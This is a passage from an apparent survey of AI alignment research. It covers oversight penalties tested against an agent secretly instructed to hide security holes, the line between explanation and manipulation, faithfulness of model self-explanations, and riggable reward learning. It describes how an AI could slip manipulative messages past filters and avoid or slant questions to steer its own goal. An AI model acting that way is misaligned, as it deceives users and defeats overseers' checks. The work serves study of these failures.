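Much of the work above is theoretical or uses toy worlds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. In place of the AI's ability to reach other goals, they use scores from several reviewers, such as smaller AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for an action and for a safe default. Here λ changes after every action:

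$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η is the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which corresponds to a 5% rate of harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the default is always harmless, that the reviewers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the designers can observe the harm. They also show that the result largely holds when observations are delayed or noisy.

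One test of the method used 300 real software problems. For each problem, an AI agent wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough solution. Half the time, on average, the agent was secretly told to hide a security hole in the thorough solution. A weaker model reviewed each solution ten times, and the quick solution served as the safe default.

| Method | Solutions with a hidden hole | Problems solved |
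|---|---|---|
| Always the quick solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Accepted rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accepted rate of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No restriction | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Overman and Bayati also compared their penalty with an approval threshold that adjusts itself in a similar way, based on a majority vote of the reviewers. The two did about equally well under steady conditions. When the chance of a secret instruction jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, harm rose well above the target with the threshold but stayed within about two percentage points of the target with the penalty.

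The restriction worked, but it removed most of the improvement in problems solved. At an accepted rate of 5%, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always choosing the quick solution, compared with 17 points more without any restriction. In a text-based adventure game with moral choices, an accepted rate of 15% reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the average reward, although another call to an AI model decided what counted as a violation.

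These tests involved very little search. The agent chose from three solutions in the software test and about five actions at a time in the game, so it couldn't search thousands of options for one that the reviewers happened to overrate. The method also depends on finding out afterwards whether an action did harm. A later inspection can find a security hole, but someone who has been skilfully manipulated may never report it. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average.

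### When the Goodhart effect returns

If a model's errors were always small, a threshold would be safe under any amount of search, because every action that passed would nearly meet the standard. But maximising the model would also be fairly safe, since the chosen action could fall short of the best one by at most twice the largest error. A restriction has the advantage when the model is usually right but occasionally very wrong, because a maximiser seeks out overrated actions, whereas a restricted AI takes one only if it also serves the AI's own goal.

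The Goodhart effect therefore returns when the AI's goal favours the same actions that the restriction wrongly allows, and it gets stronger as the AI considers more options. Suppose a filter has a 10% chance of missing each manipulative message, independently of the others. If the AI considers 10 manipulative messages, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. If it considers 50, the chance is 99.5%. So a filter that worked for one AI may fail for a more capable one, even though the filter is just as accurate.

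A second filter with independent errors would reduce the chance to about 10% for 10 messages, but for 500 messages the chance would again be above 99%. Filters built from similar language models would probably help less, since they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Training an AI to get its messages past a filter is also a form of search, even if the finished AI writes only one message at a time.

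Making the restriction stricter is also risky, because doing nothing isn't always safe. A filter that blocks every frightening message will also block a warning about a gas leak. Since a restriction can only block what an AI says, it can't make the AI tell people something they need to hear.

Designers can also change the goal that the AI pursues within the restriction. If it picked the shortest accurate message instead of the most persuasive one, the missed message might be no more likely to be picked than any other, and the risk could stay close to 0.1%. This is harder to do with an assistant that developers train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because people may react best to the messages that a filter should stop.

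## Explaining without manipulating

A filter that stops manipulative messages must distinguish them from honest explanations. Armstrong took up this problem in *How much can value learning be disentangled?* after a reader called David suggested that there is probably a reasonable way to define "manipulation", at least in principle. If so, designers might be able to forbid manipulation before they know what people value. Armstrong's intuitions had once favoured this view, but he had come to doubt it.

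Armstrong starts with why an AI might manipulate people. It may need them to do something that helps it reach its goal, or its goal may include their mental states. Even a friendly AI would have a goal of the second kind, because it would want people to be happy rather than miserable. And almost any AI that isn't perfectly indifferent to what people do can gain by influencing them. He therefore expects most designs, friendly or not, to have an incentive to manipulate, and asks whether a rule could forbid it.

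The rule would still have to allow explanations. Someone who honestly explains a difficult subject will simplify it, leave out details that are arguably relevant, stress whatever helps the listener and play down whatever would confuse them. A clever manipulator does all of this too, and requiring both to tell the truth doesn't distinguish them. An AI could tell a patient that 95% of people survive an operation or that 5% die, and the choice may affect whether the patient agrees to it. Armstrong points out that an AI could tell people the whole truth and still manipulate them through the order in which it presents the facts.

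The only difference Armstrong can find between explanation and manipulation is that people understand the situation better after an explanation. Understanding is hard to measure, and making it the AI's goal brings back the original problem, because designers would be rewarding the AI for producing particular mental states. They would also be judging the AI by its results, whereas people usually think of manipulation in terms of the methods used. Armstrong concludes that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, although extreme manipulation is clearly different from explanation.

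David answered that the post only shows that naive definitions fail. He thought that a good definition plausibly exists, but that it might be too complex to grasp, or that people might use one word for several conflicting ideas.

### Is better understanding enough?

One commenter objected that, by Armstrong's reasoning, a teacher who wants a student to understand something is manipulating the student. The commenter added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, see secular education as indoctrination. He thought we could still distinguish teaching from manipulation, but only by using some of our own values.

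The commenter hoped to avoid this, since facts don't depend on what anyone wants and there might be a value-neutral method for sharing them. Others answered that nobody can learn every fact, so something has to determine which ones they learn. Armstrong added that as people understand more, they also tend to become more individualist and less respectful of traditional practices. He generally likes these changes but can see why people with different values would object.

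The same commenter borrowed an idea from computer security, where allowing only what is on an approved list is usually safer than blocking only what is on a banned list. Designers could similarly specify what counts as explaining and reject everything else, so they wouldn't need a complete list of manipulative tricks. Armstrong thought explanation could be defined, but he wasn't confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could be.

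An example from another commenter shows why the two may come apart. In a simple version, Alice has to choose between two options and is too optimistic about both, but she ranks them correctly. An AI then shows her a great many genuine results from option B and none from option A:

| | Option A | Option B | Better-looking option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average payoff | 0.50 | 0.67 | B |
| Alice's estimate before | 1.00 | 2.00 | B |
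| Alice's estimate after | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |

The AI has told her nothing false, and her estimates are closer to the truth than before. But she now picks option A and loses about 0.17 each time. The commenter would call this manipulation if the AI did it intentionally.

The commenter who had brought up teachers proposed choosing facts by their value of information, which is how much a person can expect learning something to improve their decisions. The AI would estimate this from a rough model of the person's beliefs and preferences, and it wouldn't have to aim for any particular state of mind. Alice's case shows a problem with this. Suppose her uncertainty about each payoff follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. By her own beliefs, learning B's true payoff is worth about 0.08, because she could switch to A if B turned out to be worse. The value of information is never negative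 when calculated from the listener's beliefs, so the AI can't use it to predict that she will lose 0.17.

The AI knows both payoffs, so it could instead calculate the real effect on Alice. The commenter who proposed the example disliked this as a definition of manipulation. True news that only makes someone sadder leaves them worse off, yet passing it on hardly seems manipulative. The calculation could still be useful to a careful AI, since it would show that Alice should also see some results from option A. For this, the AI has to know that Alice is choosing between these options and wants the higher payoff. This is a small part of her values, which a rough model could probably supply.

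### Two routes to manipulation

The comment that proposes restricting an AI by an imprecise model of approval or utility also divides manipulation into two kinds. In the first, the AI gives someone a false understanding of the situation. The commenter thinks this kind is easier to prevent, because an AI might test a person's understanding by simulating how well they could predict things. For example, a patient who understands an operation should be able to predict roughly how long the recovery will take and what will probably happen without surgery.

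In the second kind, the AI changes the balance among a person's motives. The commenter imagines an AI resembling Robin Hanson, an economist known for writing about hidden motives, that explains to one part of the mind how other parts work. The AI could also draw the person's attention to some motives and away from others. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to have cake. An AI could describe the cake's filling or remind her of her last blood test. She may already know about both, and her predictions about the cake may stay the same, but the AI's choice of which to mention is likely to affect which motive she acts on.

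Jan Kulveit sets out a similar picture of the mind in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He suggests that many subsystems each track something, such as hunger or social status, and create a need to act when it is not at the desired level. Decisions come from the interaction of these subsystems, which may bargain, get stuck in conflict, or leave one in charge. A utility function may then describe a single subsystem better than it describes the whole person. Kulveit calls this a best guess and says he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience.

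If he is right, the two kinds of manipulation will often overlap, because motives act through the same mental models as beliefs. For example, he says that a person whose mind strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about. A message that convinced someone they would fail could therefore cause the failure and so pass a test of prediction.

The commenter considers the problem unsolvable in general but thinks the imprecise model may help. The reply was that a definition of manipulation needs some human values but not all of them, which fits Armstrong's view of low impact. Kulveit gives another reason for hope. He expects the subsystems to agree easily on some things, such as that it is better not to die a horrible death. An AI wouldn't need to know the exact balance of someone's motives to predict that they would object to a message that made them suicidal.

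### Testing understanding by prediction

Researchers already use prediction to test explanations, mostly those that language models give for their own answers. The basic measure, counterfactual simulatability, comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A person reads a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model would answer a different question. A good explanation should let the person make predictions about many other questions, and those predictions should be right.

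*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates how a correct answer can come with a bad explanation. A model is asked whether dolphins swim. It answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has given the user a false picture of the model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted what each model would answer about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from the same real data sets as the originals and differed from them in at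 most two features, such as the patient's age. The 7,000 pairs of cases covered health, business and ethics.

The measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

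However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue straight, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It chose to continue and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Most misleading explanations seem to have had a less troubling cause. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information.

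All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, with and without its explanation, then predicted the model's answer to a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
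|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People's gain was only about 5% by the measure Mayne and colleagues used, although the two studies used different questions and aren't strictly comparable. With 100 questions of each of seven types, the improvement comes to about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably.

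The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the second question, but they could also distract people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that persuades without revealing how the model will answer. Such explanations sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

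The rise in confidence is more worrying than the small rise in accuracy. An AI trained to make people *feel* that they understand could score well with explanations that teach them almost nothing. A test therefore has to check people's predictions, not just ask them whether an explanation was helpful.

An AI choosing between explanations can't try each one on the person first, so it would need to simulate the person's predictions, as the commenter suggested. Hong and Roth's results suggest that this is hard. A language model acting as judge matched the human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is more encouraging, citing earlier evidence that simulated predictions correlate with people's own judgements of how useful explanations are. But a filter for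 individual messages needs to be right about the particular person, and a simulation could often be wrong about that person even if it is right about which kinds of explanation are useful on average.

Developers could also use such a test to train the AI. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour. This could make models easier to monitor, but a high score shows only that the model is predictable. For instance, a model might accurately explain that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". Users could then predict its refusals perfectly, but the rule would still be a bad one. Training against the test also carries the usual risk of a Goodhart effect, since the model may find explanations that work for the simulated reader but mislead a real one.

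These studies measure how well people understand an AI, which is the right thing to test when the AI is explaining its own plans. When it explains an operation or an investment, the test should ask about that instead. The result also depends on which questions are asked. For example, Alice would do better than before on "How much does option B pay?" but worse on "Which option pays more?"

### A procedure for choosing explanations

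The commenter didn't say how an AI would apply the imprecise model. One possible procedure has five steps:

1. Generate several true explanations that differ in what they include, what they stress and how they order it.
2. Simulate what the person would believe after each one, and test those beliefs with questions that matter for the person's decision.
3. Predict how each explanation would change what the person cares about and how strongly.
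4. Discard every explanation that the person would disapprove of, according to the learned model, if they knew how the AI had chosen it and what effect it would have.
5. Choose among the rest by a rule that takes no account of what the person will decide.

The simulated test in step 2 and the restriction in step 4 come from the comment, and step 3 follows from its second kind of manipulation. The rest is a reconstruction, including the way the steps fit together. If step 5 picks the shortest explanation, the AI solves

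$$e^* = \arg\min_{e}\ \text{length}(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(e) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ A(e) \ge t$$

where *M*(*e*) is the share of test questions that the person would get wrong after explanation *e*, and ε is the largest share the designers will accept. *A*(*e*) is the predicted approval and *t* is an approval threshold, as in the chess example.

Armstrong's objection about rewarding mental states still applies, but less strongly, because the AI has to bring the person to a minimum level of understanding and gains nothing by pushing their beliefs further. The approval in step 4 should also come from the person as they are before the explanation. Otherwise an explanation could pass by making them approve of it, much as flattery could raise Hugh's ratings.

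The procedure works only if a rough model of a person is accurate enough to predict their disapproval. Christiano is optimistic about this in *Corrigibility* (2017), because he thinks an AI doesn't need a particularly accurate model of people's preferences to predict that they don't want it to lie to them. If the AI is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative, it shouldn't be hard to predict that they would object. He argues that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a subtle deception, so an AI clever enough to deceive people should also be able to recognise deception.

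Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety, suggested that this judgement only seems easy to humans. Christiano disagreed and expected evidence on the question long before anyone built a superintelligent system. Today's language models can recognise lies in a written description, which gives his view some support. However, he was mostly discussing situations like those in training, and he set aside the possibility that the predictor would fail elsewhere. Such a failure matters here because step 1 may produce an unusual explanation that the model wrongly accepts.

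Christiano also argues that imprecision could be less dangerous in an AI that wants to be corrected. Even if it knows a person's preferences only approximately, it can tell that the person would want it to learn them better. An AI that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term values may work against the person as soon as those values differ slightly from the person's. The procedure needs an AI that wants to be corrected, since the other kind would have a reason to look for explanations that get past step 4.

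### The billionaire and his valet

Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* gives a good test case in which an ageing billionaire must divide his money among his grandnephews in his will. He asks his valet for the family photograph albums to help him decide, but he won't have time to look through all of them. The valet can change who gets the money by putting a few well-chosen pictures on top. Armstrong considers this clearly manipulative. It would be much better to choose a representative selection, or to ask the billionaire what his criteria are and choose representative photographs relevant to them.

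Suppose there are two grandnephews, Felix and Oscar, and that 60% of the photographs of each show him doing something kind. The valet has room for ten pictures of each:

| Selection | Kind photographs of Felix | Kind photographs of Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to favour Felix | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Representative | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Every photograph is genuine, but after seeing the first selection, the billionaire would probably expect, wrongly, that most of the other pictures of Oscar show him being unkind or indifferent. Step 2 detects this error using only the fact that kindness matters to the billionaire, with no other information about how he wants to divide the money.

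Now suppose he knows both young men well, and no selection will change his opinion of their kindness. The valet puts a picture of Felix as a baby, asleep in the billionaire's arms, on top of the pile. The billionaire feels fonder of Felix, but his predictions stay accurate, so step 2 finds nothing wrong. Step 4 should still work, because he would almost certainly object if he knew the valet had picked the picture to get Felix a larger share. A model could predict this without information about how much he loves each young man.

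Armstrong also describes harder versions of the case. In one, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes to be flattered and would admit it after a little gentle coaxing. The billionaire might disapprove of photographs chosen for flattery before the coaxing and be glad of them afterwards. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, and whether it would be acceptable to use manipulative techniques to get him to admit the truth. In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he has a false picture of what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, the man he was, or the man he thinks he was. Somebody has to decide whose approval counts, and more accurate predictions of approval wouldn't settle that.

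In the last version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress low administrative costs, tell moving stories, or introduce him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to compare charities by how much good they do. He could emphasise health, animals or economic development. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's present values, and each could lead him to a different charity and different values.

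Here a good explanation of any of these approaches could pass the filter, so the result depends on step 5. If the valet picks the passing explanation that best promotes his favourite charity, he controls where the money goes, even though the billionaire would approve of the explanation. If he picks the shortest, the result may be arbitrary, but he isn't steering it. Armstrong says something similar about his own partial remedies, such as making an AI indifferent to certain kinds of influence, which he writes can at best turn the manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process".

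### Methods, outcomes or motives

The valet also raises the question of what makes an influence manipulative. Armstrong first considers methods such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. These are clearly bad, and he finds it very plausible that an AI could learn from examples to avoid them. But if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable, hour-long conversation, avoiding these methods would achieve little, and no list of forbidden methods could be complete.

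He therefore turns to outcomes, comparing what the AI has led a person to do, believe or value with some idealised version of the result. The AI could aim for a range of acceptable results instead of a single one. It could also know what the right result depends on without knowing the result itself, as when a person ought to value whatever is in a certain safe. Even so, Armstrong thinks the AI would have to do almost all the work of establishing human values, and he asks why it shouldn't then maximise them. One reason, suggested by the experiments on over-optimisation, is that the AI's estimate of those values might still be too rough.

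In the discussion under the post, Christiano thought a definition could refer to what the AI is trying to achieve instead of relying on surface behaviour or long-term outcomes. If somebody asked whether he wanted his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was. He proposed testing the AI by asking about its purpose. If it answers that it wants him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency, unless the AI has constructed an elaborate set of lies. Christiano liked this test because an AI that behaves well is very different from one that maintains such lies, with no unclear cases in between.

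Armstrong thought this was better than other versions he had seen but doubted that the AI's answers would be informative enough. A scheming valet could say that he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible, which would be true in a sense. Armstrong also thought the test was little help in cases like the charities, where the AI has to work out the person's preferences.

Dai described a case in which an AI with no bad motive openly offers to discuss whether Christiano should adopt some value, and honestly tries to present the best arguments on both sides. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased towards certain kinds of argument, and in trying to make the arguments easy to understand, it also makes them very convincing. Christiano could question it for as long as he liked, get honest answers, and still end up with the wrong value.

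Dai then asked whether the AI should answer to the person as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano chose the present person, because only then would the AI tend to correct its own mistakes about what they want. Dai pointed out that the AI can influence that person, so the standard shifts with the AI's errors. Christiano accepted this. He wanted the AI to change people's values only in ways they want, so that they would be no worse off than if they had thought things through in the normal way. He considered competence in moral questions a separate and less urgent problem. Dai replied that people may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, which would leave much of the choice to the AI.

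Dai's example shows that a filter, at least, can't judge an AI by its motives alone. The AI he describes uses no forbidden method and hides nothing, yet it can lead someone badly astray. One can call that a mistake and reserve "manipulation" for deliberate cases, but the person needs protection from both. Step 2 might help if the AI also had to show that the person could state the best objections to what it had told them, but not if the AI's bias prevented it from recognising those objections.

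Motives still matter, as Shah argued in the same discussion. Suppose the valet persuades the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs. Shah sees nothing wrong with this if the valet does it because the billionaire is very frugal. If he does it because such charities are easier for him to evaluate, he is putting his own convenience first. The conversation and the resulting will could be the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the message can't distinguish them. If the AI follows the rule for step 5, the procedure partly avoids this problem, because the designers choose the motive when they write that rule.

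Shah thought that developers could, with high confidence but not certainty, train an AI to have the right motives, and agreed that testing for them would be hard. Manipulation still lacks a good definition. A more recent forum post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, raises the concern that a safeguard based on human desires may fail because an AI can manipulate those desires. The post seeks a definition of manipulation that an AI couldn't game and that would survive large changes in the AI's concepts.

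In the charities example, Shah suggested that the AI should ideally describe all the approaches it expects would convince the billionaire, then ask which he would endorse. This leaves the final choice to him, although the AI still writes the list.

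## Asking questions without shaping the answers

An AI that asks the billionaire which approach he would endorse has to word the question, and the wording can change his answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same in both versions, but the answers were very different:

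| Wording | Chose the certain result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 22% | 78% |

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently if they had seen the other version. An AI that used only one version would have drawn a confident conclusion about their attitude to risk, but it would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the other version.

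Part of the difference may arise because the descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader may reasonably take it to mean at least 200. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this with 1,697 American adults and four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when they read about gains and 47.5% of the time when they read about losses. When the descriptions covered both gains and losses, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The gap shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 10, whereas in earlier, smaller studies it had typically disappeared.

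DeKay also tried descriptions that left out more. When people read only about the good side of the certain option and the bad side of the gamble, they chose the gamble 11% of the time. When they read only about the bad side of the certain option and the good side of the gamble, they chose it 82% of the time. An AI could therefore change people's choices substantially using only true statements, by selecting which side of each option to mention.

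These experiments compare groups, so they don't show what happens in any one person's mind. But they fit Armstrong's view that people judge within small mental models. Someone who has never compared the two programmes may have no preference between them until a question makes them think about rescues or about deaths, in which case the question has helped to create the preference that their answer seems to reveal.

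### The incentive to ask leading questions

An AI may also have a reason to choose the wording that suits it. Suppose it will pursue whichever goal the user states, and that goal A is easier to achieve than goal B, so the AI earns 10 if the user states A and 2 if the user states B. After a neutral question, the user states A half the time. After a leading question, the user states A 90% of the time. The expected scores are

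$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$$

so the AI asks the leading question. It doesn't need to care about A beforehand or dislike the user. The incentive exists because the user's answer determines both what the AI tries to do and how well it can expect to score. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already described a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the learning.

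Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of the problem. "Online" means that the AI acts on its reward function while it is still learning it. A learning process is a rule that gives each reward function *R* a probability *P*(*R* | *h*) after a complete history *h* of the AI's actions and observations. The AI chooses the policy π with the highest value of

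$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$$

The policy affects this sum by changing both what happens and which reward function the AI uses to score it.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI can't change the average reward function it will end up with. In symbols,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

has to be the same for every policy, and this must hold from each point in the AI's history onwards. The process with the leading question is riggable, because the average is half A and half B after the neutral question but 90% A after the leading one.

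A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the AI can discover but not alter:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say:

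| What the child expects | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either career | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

When the parents agree, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. When they answer independently, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it can't shift the average by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on whom it asks, and no fact about the world determines which answer is right.

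Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to bad outcomes. For example, suppose an AI will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is supposed to earn a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The AI will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

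Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history, so the AI would behave the same way under both. This is only limited reassurance, because the counterpart may need peculiar reward functions. In one counterpart for the parents who answer independently, if both would recommend banking, the child's true reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

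Their other main theorem is about an AI giving up reward to influence the answer. Suppose the leading question lowers the reward by 2 points whichever goal the user states, perhaps because it takes longer to ask. The AI now expects 9.2 − 2 = 7.2, which is still more than 6. Yet the leading question is worse under both goals, since it leaves 8 instead of 10 under A and 0 instead of 2 under B. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an AI with an unriggable process never does this if it acts optimally, but that any riggable process will lead to it for some choice of the reward functions being learned.

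### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to base the AI's goal on what it would have learned under a default policy fixed in advance. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a note in an envelope. An AI told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. If its goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, writing a note gains it nothing.

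For the user with two goals, the default could be the neutral question. The AI would then serve the goal the user would have stated in reply to it, so asking a leading question would only give the AI worse evidence about that goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world, where an agent walks to a parent to ask about its career and then collects money or a stethoscope. Each step costs 0.1. The ordinary agent accepts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent follows what the mother would say, which the researchers also used as the standard for the true reward:

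| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | True reward, ordinary agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

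The middle row is perhaps the most worrying for an AI that is supposed to consult people. Until the agent asks, its reward function is an equal mixture of the two careers, and taking the money is worth 4.9 under that mixture. The agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. Monitoring an AI's questions for bias would not reveal this failure, because the agent never asks one.

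The other remedy is an algebraic correction, which the designers add after each action to restore the average reward function. A neutral question leads on average to 0.5A + 0.5B and the leading question to 0.9A + 0.1B, so the correction for the leading question is −0.4A + 0.4B. If the user then states A, the AI maximises 0.6A + 0.4B. If the user states B, it maximises −0.4A + 1.4B. The average is 0.5A + 0.5B, so the AI no longer gains by asking the leading question. However, if the user states B, the AI works against A, although nobody said that A was bad.

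Both remedies require the designers to make decisions before the AI starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. But people need to be able to correct an AI that has misunderstood them. The designers also have to define what counts as asking a question, which raises the symbol grounding problem again.

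The remedies don't ensure that the default is a fair question either. If the designers chose the leading question as the default, the process would be uninfluenceable but would still favour A. In the disease problem, neither wording is obviously neutral, so an AI with no motive to steer people can still do so by accident.

### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong tries to limit this accidental influence by keeping the hypothetical questions in his procedure short. In *One-step hypothetical preferences* he considers brief events, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that would make a person form a mental model and make a judgement within it. The person needn't answer aloud. He imagines each event as the first in a short period, such as a week, so that earlier questions have not already changed the person.

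The questions can be about unfamiliar things, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe of them. Armstrong describes this as a minimal version of Coherent Extrapolated Volition that asks only for people's first reaction to a new problem.

The AI would estimate the answers to these questions rather than ask them all, and the estimates would go into the utility function *U*<sub>H</sub>. A commenter worried that a person might answer at random and later invent reasons for the answer to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that this isn't relevant to questions nobody asks.

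*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI trying to learn how much someone would pay for a small violin. In theory, the AI could consider the person's answers to many versions of the question. The price might depend on whether it asked in the morning or the evening, and on whether it mentioned that the violin is handmade. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed.

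The AI could still use what it had learned from other objects. Suppose this person usually offers 1 unit less than their average in the morning and 2 units more for anything described as handmade. If they offer 7 for the handmade violin one morning, the AI can estimate that they would offer 8 at a typical time of day, or 6 if the word "handmade" were also left out. It can't tell from the prices whether to remove the effect of that word, because the person may value craftsmanship or may just find the word pleasant. Armstrong would decide using the person's preferences about their own preferences.

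He excludes long conversations because more interaction gives the questioner more power to create extreme preferences. Questions that don't look manipulative individually can have a large combined effect. If a question multiplies the odds that someone will say A by 1.1, it raises an even chance to only 52%, but twenty such questions would raise it to 87%.

Long reasoning also mixes several preferences together. Armstrong gives the example of a relic in the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame, which ten firefighters could save at a 10% risk that all of them die. In his answer, he considers the relic's history, the people who would miss it, the firefighters' ages and the risks firefighters accept in their work, and he treats the danger as roughly equivalent to one certain death. He would record these as separate preferences, together with his views on how to reason about them. The final verdict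 depends on which of them he happened to think of.

This approach loses some of people's best thinking. A commenter on the violin example asked why the later answers should count as tainted, since we usually expect opinions to improve with thought. Someone might change their mind about eating meat after reading a whole book, and a one-step question would miss this. Armstrong allows wishes such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X", but only when a short and probably harmless stream of information would satisfy the condition. Christiano's approval function allows a few hours of reflection, which seems a reasonable compromise for many practical decisions but very little for population ethics.

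Short questions don't prevent framing effects, either, because the disease problem is a short question. Armstrong accepts that answers to different wordings will contradict each other and treats the pattern as information. But if an AI averages the answers, the result depends on which wordings it includes. Across all of DeKay's versions, people chose the gamble 31% of the time when they read about gains and 42% when they read about losses.

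### Dai's two stages

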